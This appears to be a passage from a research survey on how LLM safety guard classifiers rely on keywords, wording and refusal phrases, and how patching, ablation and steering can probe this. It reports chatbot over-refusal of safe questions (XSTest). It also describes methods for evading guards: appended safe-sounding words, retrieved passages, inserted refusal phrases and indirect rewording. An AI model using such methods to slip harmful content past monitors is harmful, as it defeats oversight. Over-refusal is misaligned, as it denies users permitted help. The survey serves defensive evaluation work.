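One objection is that nobody sends prompts like these. A guard might treat gibberish as suspicious, and a few dozen alarming words could suggest a harmful topic even without grammar. The random strings partly address the concern about gibberish because they are gibberish too. But a language model's vocabulary also contains rare words and fragments, so the two kinds of string differ in more than their association with harm. A better comparison would use equally common words that aren't associated with either label.

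The second point is harder to answer. A bag of words with no clear meaning has no clear correct label either. The experiment shows that the words can push a guard toward "harmful" when there is no other evidence, but a real sentence might contain enough other evidence to outweigh them.

#### Adding words to harmful prompts

The second experiment avoids this problem. Tasawong and colleagues took 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures excessive refusals, and added up to 100 words associated with safe prompts to the end of each. One such ending was "? I What How can game As". The original request is still there, so the correct label is still "harmful".

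With the endings added, NemoGuard accepted 135 of the 683 harmful prompts and WildGuard accepted 20. The guards would have missed some of these anyway. Their ordinary results on OR-Bench imply that, without the endings, NemoGuard missed about 40 and WildGuard about 5. The endings therefore raised NemoGuard's miss rate from roughly 6 to 20 percent and WildGuard's from roughly 1 to 3 percent.

This is stronger evidence than the bags of words gave, because the prompts have a definite meaning and the added words don't change it. It also shows that two guards can differ greatly in how much they depend on such words. The endings are still unnatural, so the result is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary users.

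#### Different benchmarks

Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's performance on six benchmarks with how often the associated words appeared in each. In XSTest's safe prompts, 29 percent of the words were associated with safety, close to the 33 percent in WildGuard's training data. WildGuard's precision on XSTest was 98.4, meaning that 98.4 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On OR-Bench, safety-associated words made up 15 percent of the words in the safe prompts, and precision was 39.9.

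The pattern isn't consistent, however. The safe prompts in JailbreakBench had the smallest share of safety-associated words, 4 percent, but precision was 68.8. Precision also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in a benchmark, so it doesn't measure false alarms alone.

Results on XSTest are evidence that WildGuard does not mainly count these words. Safety-associated words were more common in XSTest's harmful prompts (36 percent) than in its safe ones, and harm-associated words were equally common in both (about 13 percent). A guard that relied only on the proportions of these words would do worse than chance, but WildGuard achieved an F1 score of 94.8. The words can shift WildGuard's verdicts, but it also uses other information.

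#### Subtracting the effect of the words

Finally, the researchers tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran the guard on the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(x) = f(x) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } x)$$

Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning but leave the keywords in place, so that the shuffled score measures the effect of the keywords alone. The weight λ depends on the proportion of associated words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction.

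Suppose a harmless prompt scores 1, its shuffled version scores 4, λ is 0.3 and α is 1. The corrected score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the guard no longer flags the prompt. If the shuffled score is the same for a harmful prompt that scores 3, its corrected score is 1.8 and it stays flagged, but a harmful prompt that scores only 1 also falls to −0.2 and gets through.

The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. Recall is the percentage of harmful prompts that the guard catches.

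| Strength α | Precision, correcting for harm words | Recall, correcting for harm words | Precision, correcting for safe words | Recall, correcting for safe words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 69.2 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 93.6 |
| 0.4 | 71.5 | 92.2 | 67.8 | 94.3 |
| 0.8 | 73.9 | 89.1 | 66.1 | 94.8 |
| 1.0 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 65.1 | 95.0 |

Correcting fully for harm-associated words raises precision from 69.2 to 75.0 but lowers recall from 93.6 to 86.3. F1 rises only from 79.6 to 80.2, and partial correction gives the highest F1, 80.8. Correcting for safety-associated words lowers precision, raises recall, and lowers F1 to 77.2.

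Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the keywords helped produce some correct verdicts as well as mistakes. That seems right, since even a weak clue is useful on average. But raising a guard's threshold also tends to increase precision and lower recall, so without a comparison at equal recall, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing the keywords' influence and how much from making the guard more lenient. Shuffling also preserves a lot of meaning, because a reader can often guess what a scrambled request was about.

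All of these experiments concern prompts. Tasawong and colleagues didn't test whether guards depend on similar words when they check a chatbot's responses.

### Harmless text around a query

Ordinary text placed next to a request can also change a guard's verdict. Many chatbots use retrieval, where the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's query. If the guard sees the combined text, harmless documents may affect its decision.

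*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding text to a harmful query changes a guard's verdict. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages of at least 1,000 characters to each of 6,795 queries and compared the verdicts with and without them. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. Each guard's flip rate is the share of queries whose verdict changed.

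The passages changed an average of 10.9 percent of verdicts on queries, ranging from about 3 percent for the most stable guard to 24 percent for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72 percent of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

She and her colleagues also tested the guards on 54,179 chatbot responses. For each response, they changed only whether the guard saw the passages along with the query. This flipped 8.4 percent of verdicts. They checked 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64 percent were for the worse.

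A single retrieved passage caused many flips, and adding more made little difference for most guards. The passages' relevance wasn't the main cause. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, flips on queries became less common for three guards, more common for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more common for Llama Guard 2.

She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench. The flip rate was about 14 percent, but only a third of the flips were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. So the passages made the guards miss more harmful queries and raise fewer false alarms on harmless ones, as they would if encyclopedic text pushes a guard toward "safe".

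This result resembles the one Tasawong and colleagues got by adding safety-associated words, but it comes from text that guards might really encounter, which makes it better evidence of a practical problem. It is weaker evidence that guards depend on keywords, because the passages change the input's length, format and style as well as its words. Shuffling the sentences or adding equally long text in another style could help separate these explanations.

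Simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning reduced the larger OpenAI model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate on queries for three of the five, but for four of the five it increased the share of remaining flips that were for the worse.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

*XSTest* tests the opposite error, false alarms caused by dangerous-sounding words in harmless questions. It contains 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with more than one meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others use figures of speech, harmless targets such as weeds, or safe settings such as video games. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

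A guard that flags the safe question in a pair may be overreacting to the word, and one that passes the unsafe question may be too lenient. Only a guard that classifies both correctly has shown that it can use the rest of the sentence.

The original study tested chatbots. Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions when used with its standard system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions in the group about safe settings. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the safe questions, mostly those about the private details of fictional characters.

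Without the system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused only 14 percent of the same questions. Nothing else had changed, so the effect of an alarming word depended heavily on the instructions before it. A guard model's response to such a word could likewise depend heavily on its policy.

Tasawong and colleagues ran six guards on XSTest. Their precision and recall figures make it possible to work out the number of false alarms:

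| Guard | Harmful questions caught, out of 200 | Safe questions wrongly flagged, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 183 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 154 | 7 |
| NemoGuard | 185 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma | 173 | 49 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 178 | 76 |

Llama Guard 3 has few false alarms partly because it flags fewer questions overall, and it misses 46 of the harmful ones. WildGuard does well on both false alarms and missed harmful questions. NemoGuard catches about as many harmful questions as WildGuard but wrongly flags over ten times as many safe ones.

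These results don't show that WildGuard is free of keyword dependence. *XSTest* warns that passing its test doesn't establish a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness. All of the test's prompts are short English questions, and WildGuard's training data link questions with safety. Each group also has only 25 questions, so a guard that flags none of them could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 11 percent on questions of that kind.

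### Training on pairs with the same vocabulary

Garg and colleagues' training methods change a word and keep the label, whereas *HaloGuard 1.0* matches harmful prompts with harmless ones that share much of their vocabulary. The guard's policy on arson, for instance, lists terms such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", which also appear in legitimate questions about fire investigation. The pool of training material contains 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts.

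The developers kept both members of a pair, along with all their translations and altered versions, in the same part of the data. Otherwise the guard could have been trained on a harmful prompt and then tested on its harmless counterpart, which would have made the test score harder to interpret.

Incomplete pairing can create a new shortcut, as it did in an early version of the guard. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller version of the finished guard still wrongly flagged 68.5 percent of safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1 percent in English. The paper attributes this to scarcer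 safety data in those languages.

The smaller guard, with only 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven English safety benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guards. But the guards differ in their training data, base models and policies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs. XSTest can't provide an independent check either, because the training material includes about 21,000 records based on it. A more informative experiment would be to train the same model on the same amount of data without the pairs, then replace an alarming word in each of a new set of harmless prompts and compare how often the two versions change their verdicts.

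## Changing activations inside the guard

Replacing a word can show that a verdict depends on it, but not how the network processes the word to reach that verdict. An auditor who has the guard's weights can study this by changing activations while the guard runs. Patching copies activations from one prompt's run into another's, ablation removes the output of part of the network, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Steering can also test properties that don't belong to any single word, such as how blunt a request is.

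### Patching two prompts that differ in one word

If a photo shows a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is a safe question, but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to trace how one word changes the verdicts of three vision-language models, which take an image and a text together. They instructed the models to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it wasn't. They calculated the score from the probabilities of the two answers, as with ShieldGemma, but here a high score means "safe".

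For the question about the railing, patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on both versions and save the vector it computes for every token at every layer.
2. Run the unsafe version again, but at one layer replace one token's vector with the vector from the same position in the safe run.
3. Let the later layers finish their computation and record the new score.
4. Repeat this for other tokens and layers, then patch in the opposite direction.

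The result is usually expressed as recovery, the share of the gap between the two original scores that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

If the safe version scores 0.9, the unsafe version 0.1 and the patched run 0.7, recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it changed the score as much as changing the word would.

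The two prompts must have the same number of tokens and differ at only one position. Depending on the model, only 26 to 36 of the 57 text pairs met these requirements and had both versions classified correctly. Patching ten tokens at each of 64 layers takes 640 runs per pair in each direction, though gradients can approximate the results with less compute.

In the early layers, patching the changed word's vector recovered almost the whole verdict. This effect faded in the middle layers, where patching the last token of the input began to recover the verdict instead. The table shows the first layer, counting from 0, at which patching the last token closed more than half of the gap on average.

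| Model | Number of layers | First layer with recovery above half | Recovery one layer earlier | Recovery at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The results at the two ends of the network are almost inevitable, because replacing a word's vector at the start is nearly the same as replacing the word, and the last token's vector in the final layer determines the answer. The layers where the effect shifts from the word to the last token are more informative. Patching any single token between those two had a much smaller average effect, although the information may be spread over several of those tokens.

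The change may also be less abrupt than it looks, because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured it using probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere, and it recommends also using a measure such as the difference between the two answers' logits.

In these pairs, changing the word also changes the correct label, so the experiment shows how a word that should matter influences the guard's verdict. To study keyword dependence, an auditor could apply the same procedure to "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?", using a guard that wrongly blocks only the first.

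The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to produce it, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations are necessary. With the toy guard, for example, patching "kill" into a version of the administrator's question with neither keyword would show that the word is sufficient. Patching a harmless word over "kill" in the original would show that "kill" isn't necessary, since "attack" remains.

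The choice of the other prompt can also affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations. It recommends replacing tokens, as in the railing example, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make models behave abnormally.

### Ablation and steering

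Ablation tests a component's effect without a second prompt. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measures the change in the verdict score. The component can be, for example, an attention head or a neuron, which is one of the thousands of units in each layer that process each token separately.

The replacement value can make a large difference. Suppose a neuron's output is always between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero changes it by about 10, far more than it ever varies, whereas setting it to its average of 10 changes it by at most 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablation as a change whose size depends on the value the experimenter substitutes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbots' answers, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

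Steering changes a vector h by adding a direction d, with a strength α that the experimenter chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A common choice for d is the average activation for one set of texts minus the average for another. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed the average difference between safe and unsafe versions at the last token, leaving out the pair being tested. Adding this direction to the unsafe run had nearly the same effect as patching in the pair's own safe activations, and it started to work at about the same layer. The direction came from other questions and images, so it couldn't have worked by carrying details of the tested pair. It probably represents something more general, such as the verdict itself.

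How far the last token's vector lay along this direction predicted the models' own verdicts, including their mistakes, better than it predicted the correct labels. Steering along such a direction can therefore change a verdict without revealing what caused the original one. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut needs a direction tied to that shortcut.

### Refusal phrases that make harmful responses look safe

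Guards that check chatbots' responses can learn to treat refusal as a sign that a response is harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two training datasets for such guards. In WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This pattern can arise because developers often get harmless responses from chatbots with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from chatbots without it.

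However, a response can contain a refusal and still give harmful help. To see how guards handle this, Feng and colleagues added each of three refusal phrases, including "I cannot fulfill your request," to 282 harmful responses. They left the rest of each response unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful". A guard failed on a response if it labeled the original harmful but labeled at least one of the three altered versions safe. As a control, the researchers inserted three other sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows results for insertions at the start of the response, as percentages of all 282.

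| Guard | Originals caught | Failures with refusal phrases | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
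| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard caught only 67.4 percent of the responses to begin with, so the phrases made it miss more than half of those it had caught. Control sentences rarely caused it to fail, which shows that inserting text isn't enough to cause this. Chatbots do write sentences like these, so the phrases are also more realistic than the strings of safe-sounding words that Tasawong and colleagues appended to prompts.

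For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the refusal phrases caused only about 2 percentage points more failures than the control sentences, so most of their failures may just reflect unstable verdicts. The phrase's position also matters. On another dataset, the smaller Llama Guard 3 failed on 8.1 percent of responses with the phrase at the start and 39.1 percent with it at the end, although Feng and colleagues report control sentences only for the start.

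The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 harmless responses, added to the dataset, that take varied approaches, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. The low failure rates of these guards fit the theory that unbalanced training data causes the shortcut. But the guards differ in other ways too, so a more direct test would train the same model with and without harmful responses that contain refusals.

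#### Parts of a refusal

Feng and colleagues also inserted fragments of two refusals and measured how often each one flipped WildGuard's verdict.

| Text inserted at the start | Failures (%) |
|---|---|
| "fulfill your request." | 0.0 |
| "I cannot." | 4.6 |
| "I cannot fulfill." | 10.0 |
| "I cannot fulfill your request." | 21.4 |
| "I apologize." | 7.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot." | 16.0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." | 37.7 |

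The words "fulfill your request" have no effect alone but more than double the failures when they follow "I apologize, but I cannot." Scoring each word separately would miss this interaction.

The researchers conclude that the effect grows as the text expresses a more complete refusal. But they based their main phrases on the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data, so the effect could also arise because WildGuard learned particular stock phrases. One of their additional results supports this explanation. "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic" is a complete refusal, but it caused only 7.1 percent failures, the same as "I apologize" alone, so the exact wording seems to matter as well as the meaning.

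Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. When a phrase flipped WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful", the refusal label also changed in only 62 percent of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 19 percent. The guards therefore often passed a harmful response while still classifying it as complying with the request.

### Switching off the responsible components

To find the parts of the network behind these errors, Feng and colleagues gave every attention head and neuron in seven of the guards an on-off switch. They left the guards' weights unchanged and trained only the switches. The aim was to divide the components into a group to keep, which should reproduce the guard's correct outputs, and a group to remove, which should reproduce the wrong verdicts that follow a refusal phrase. Training minimized

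$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-M) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

where M is the list of switch settings and 1 − M is the same list with every setting reversed. The last term penalizes removing many components. For most guards, the examples were 300 harmful responses whose verdict a refusal phrase had flipped, plus 75 refusals and 75 responses that complied.

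When the researchers switched off the components chosen for removal, the average failure rate for phrases at the start fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. For WildGuard, it fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent. The researchers had trained the switches only on phrases at the start, but the average failure rate for phrases at the end also fell, from 12.2 to 2.8 percent. The same components therefore seem to contribute to the error wherever the phrase appears. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used to train the switches, the failure rate fell from 17 to 4 percent.

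The five guards that report refusals still recognized most real ones, with the average share recognized falling only from 98.9 to 96.9 percent. This suggests that a guard can detect a refusal without treating it as proof that the response is harmless.

The removed group ranged from 0.7 percent of components in Qwen3Guard 8B to 8.6 percent in WildGuard.

Some of the improvement may come from making the guards stricter in general, since a guard that flags more responses is probably also less likely to drop a flag when a response is altered. The guards' average F1 score on unaltered responses hardly changed (75.3 before and 75.0 after), but recall rose from 71.6 to 76.7 percent, which implies that they also raised more false alarms. In the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published figures imply that precision fell from about 70 to 56 percent. Greater strictness can't explain all of the improvement,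 though, because Qwen3Guard 0.6B caught fewer harmful responses after the intervention and its failure rate still fell from 8.9 to 0.4 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components would be a useful comparison.

For WildGuard, the researchers also tried removing only one type of component:

| Components removed | Harmful responses caught (%) | Failures with refusal phrases (%) |
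|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| Heads only | 69.9 | 16.0 |
| Neurons only | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| Heads and neurons | 72.0 | 2.9 |

Removing only neurons gives a failure rate of zero but ruins the guard. The failure rate counts only responses that the guard flagged before the phrase was added, so a guard that never flagged anything would also score zero.

### The same request in blunter words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Sripad Karne tested whether guards react to how openly a request states its aim. Karne had Claude models rewrite 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. An indirect version might present the request as a hypothetical question.

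Two AI judges checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Two people also checked 100 sets of three versions. One found the intent unchanged in 97 sets and the other in all 100. They usually identified the indirect version correctly (88 and 83 percent), but got the full order right only 38 and 33 percent of the time, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

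Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts, then kept the threshold fixed. The table shows what percentage of the 647 requests each guard flagged.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59 | 74 | 76 |

Length can't explain the pattern. The flag rate rises from indirect to direct requests and again from direct to blunt ones, but the median length falls from 46 tokens to 20 and then rises to 32.

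An indirect request arguably gives less evidence of bad intent, which justifies a somewhat lower score, but the guards' misses can still lead to harmful answers. Karne also gave the requests to a chatbot, Gemma-4-31B, which refused 344 of them in blunt form but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Llama Guard 3 failed to stop 321 of the 344, and the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, failed to stop 153.

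#### Steering along the wording

To see whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard while leaving the text unchanged. Karne used half of the requests to compute the steering direction, which was the average activation for blunt versions minus the average for indirect ones. Karne added this direction at eight layers while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half, using only those that the chatbot had answered. A strength of 1 equals the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions at each layer.

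The experiment included three other directions of the same length. The first was the wording direction without the part that lies along the guard's "harm direction". The harm direction is the difference between the guard's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The second came from 450 harmless prompts, also rewritten in indirect, direct and blunt form. The third was random. The table shows the percentage of requests flagged.

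| Strength α | Wording direction | Without the harm part | From harmless prompts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

The random direction shows that moving the activations this far doesn't normally raise the flag rate. The direction from harmless prompts is a stricter comparison because it can't contain anything about the content of harmful requests. At full strength, it still makes the guard flag nearly everything. It also moves the activations along the harm direction about as far as the original wording direction does. This guard's representations of bluntness and harm therefore overlap, even when the blunt text is harmless.

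Removing the harm part weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Bluntness may also raise the score in another way, or the guard may represent harm along several directions, of which Karne removed only one. Karne acknowledges this limitation.

A strength of 1 may move the activations further than the natural difference between an indirect and a blunt request, because the pushes add up across layers. It moved them 3.3 standard deviations along the harm direction, compared with a natural difference of 2.1 for the 344 requests that the chatbot answered only in softer form. A strength of 0.5 moved them 2.4 standard deviations, and the flag rate was still 91 percent, so the main result doesn't depend on an extreme push.

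In the experiment, adding the wording direction was sufficient to make Qwen3Guard flag these requests. Subtracting it from blunt requests would test whether it is necessary for flagging them, and adding it to ordinary harmless prompts would show whether the guard then flags those too.

### Removing one shortcut can teach another

Karne then tried to train Qwen3Guard to ignore bluntness, using 450 of the requests for training and the rest for testing. After each kind of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1 percent of ordinary prompts. In the table, "indirect harmful" refers to the 105 test requests that the chatbot had answered in indirect form. The last column shows the average share of harmful prompts the guard caught on 24 other benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

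| Training data | Indirect harmful, caught | Indirect harmless, flagged | XSTest safe questions, flagged | Other benchmarks, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| A: harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| A plus OR-Bench's safe prompts | 4 | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| B: harmful requests in all three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98 | 16 | 11 | 64 |
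| C: harmful and harmless prompts in all three wordings | 89 | 1 | 9 | 55 |
| C plus OR-Bench's safe prompts | 91 | 2 | 8 | 44 |
| C plus safe prompts with alarming words, and a penalty | 88 | 1 | 5 | 52 |

Further safety training on the original requests (A) increased the guard's false alarms on XSTest from almost none to 14 percent. The harmful training prompts contained alarming words and the ordinary harmless ones rarely did, so the guard came to depend more on those words to predict the label.

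Using all three wordings of the harmful requests (B) solved the original problem but made the guard flag 16 percent of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with under 1 percent of the same prompts in their original wording. This error nearly disappeared when Karne also supplied harmless prompts in all three wordings (C).

OR-Bench has many safe prompts that look harmful, but adding them to C lowered the remaining false alarms on XSTest by only one point and lowered performance on the other benchmarks by 11 points. When they were added to A, the guard caught only 4 percent of the indirect harmful requests. Karne's explanation is that the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety because OR-Bench's safe prompts are indirect. This is plausible, although those prompts also differ from the others in topic and vocabulary.

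The last version added 450 safe requests containing alarming words, again in all three wordings. It also penalized the guard for changing the scores of harmless prompts from their original values. False alarms on XSTest fell to 5 percent, but the guard caught only 23 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 36 percent for C.

When Karne repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3, the side effects were larger. Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised the share of indirect ones caught from 5 to 99 percent, but the guard then flagged 38 percent of indirect harmless prompts. After training on harmful and harmless prompts in all three wordings, it still flagged 30 percent of XSTest's safe questions; the last version flagged 13 percent. Each of these results is an average over three training runs. The indirect test requests came from the same rewriting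 process as the training data, so the other benchmarks are a better guide to how well the training works in general.

### Controls for internal interventions

A programming error can make an ablation remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2. Each layer of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads, and the layer mixes their outputs before passing them on. The code set part of this mixture to zero, which removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang compared this code with a corrected version on the task of completing a repeated sequence of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

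Huang then used the corrected version to show how to check such a list. Huang chose the top five heads using half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for groups of five random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random groups had as large an average effect as the chosen group. However, a comparison with arithmetic questions didn't clearly show that the chosen heads were specific to copying words, and the evidence was even weaker in a larger repeat.

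An auditor who finds that removing certain neurons stops a false alarm on "kill" should compare them with control neurons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), for instance, compared each suspected safety neuron with 300 control neurons, drawn from each layer in proportion to the number of suspected neurons there. The auditor should also confirm that the guard still catches harmful requests, since damaging it enough would stop the false alarm too.

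The measure of success needs to be able to show an ablation's effect. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5 percent right, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. An ablation could likewise make a nearly certain guard less confident without changing its verdict, which is a good reason to record the log-odds as well as the label.

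Interventions that push activations far outside their normal range are also hard to interpret. When Karne doubled the strength of the random push to 2, Qwen3Guard's flag rate fell from 26 to 7 percent. At that strength, a push in any direction might change the verdict by damaging the network. Replacing a component's output with its average or patching in activations from a real prompt reduces this risk. Neither method eliminates it, because a real activation can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the run.

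### Directions that seem to carry a feature

Researchers sometimes patch only the part of a vector that lies along one direction, which they train to change the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can change the output even if the network never uses that direction to carry the information being studied.

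Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and computes three activations:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only the third activation carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on inputs 1 and 3, which gives activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). We then patch from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the two activations that play no part in the computation. The difference between the runs is (2, 0, 2), and its part along this direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched activations are (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The activation that really carries the input hasn't changed, but someone who saw only this result would conclude that the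 direction carries it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something to the other. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching all the neurons of one layer strengthened the preference by 8 percent, but patching a single trained direction among those neurons removed 47 percent of it. After they discarded the part of the direction that couldn't affect later layers, the patch removed only 13.5 percent. Most of the original effect therefore depended on combining that irrelevant part with a normally inactive one.

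In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the remaining parts must have a combined effect of −2. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find the part with an effect of 3. In one small Qwen model judging movie reviews, a trained direction moved the output about three times as far as the whole vector. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

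They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole vector for comparison. If patching the trained direction has a larger effect, it is debatable whether the excess is an illusion, because the direction really does change the output. Other researchers have argued that the excess can reveal a hidden structure in the network. For an auditor, though, a direction that can make a guard return "unsafe" is different from the one that normally does so when the input contains "kill".

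This problem is less of a concern for the directions that Karne and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used, because those directions are differences between averages and were not trained to have a large effect. Feng and colleagues did train their switches to reproduce an error. They removed whole heads and neurons rather than a direction, but the training may still have selected components that can reduce the error without being its usual cause.

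### Backup components

Removing a component can have little effect even if the guard normally relies on it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer in a language model that was recalling facts, another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

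*Every Ablation Is a Dose* explains some of these cases differently, without any other component taking over. Suppose one head adds 5 to a guard's score, and a second head always responds by subtracting 40 percent of that amount. Together they add 3. Removing the first head leaves the second with nothing to respond to, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The second head was already a counterweight before the ablation, although the smaller drop makes it look as if the network had repaired itself. On the task with the two names, all seven heads that fitted the paper's mathematical account were counterweights of this kind.

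In either case, measuring components one at a time can underestimate their importance, just as deleting one keyword at a time does with the toy guard. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats the search after each round of removals, which can reveal backup neurons. An auditor can also remove suspected components together, as Feng and colleagues did, and compare the result with removing each one alone.

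## Where interventions contradicted attributions

An attribution method can give a word almost no credit for a verdict even though the classifier flags most harmless sentences that contain it. Balkır and colleagues found such a case when they compared LIME and SHAP with their own measures of necessity and sufficiency. The six hate speech classifiers they studied are safety classifiers in the broad sense, since they label text as acceptable or not.

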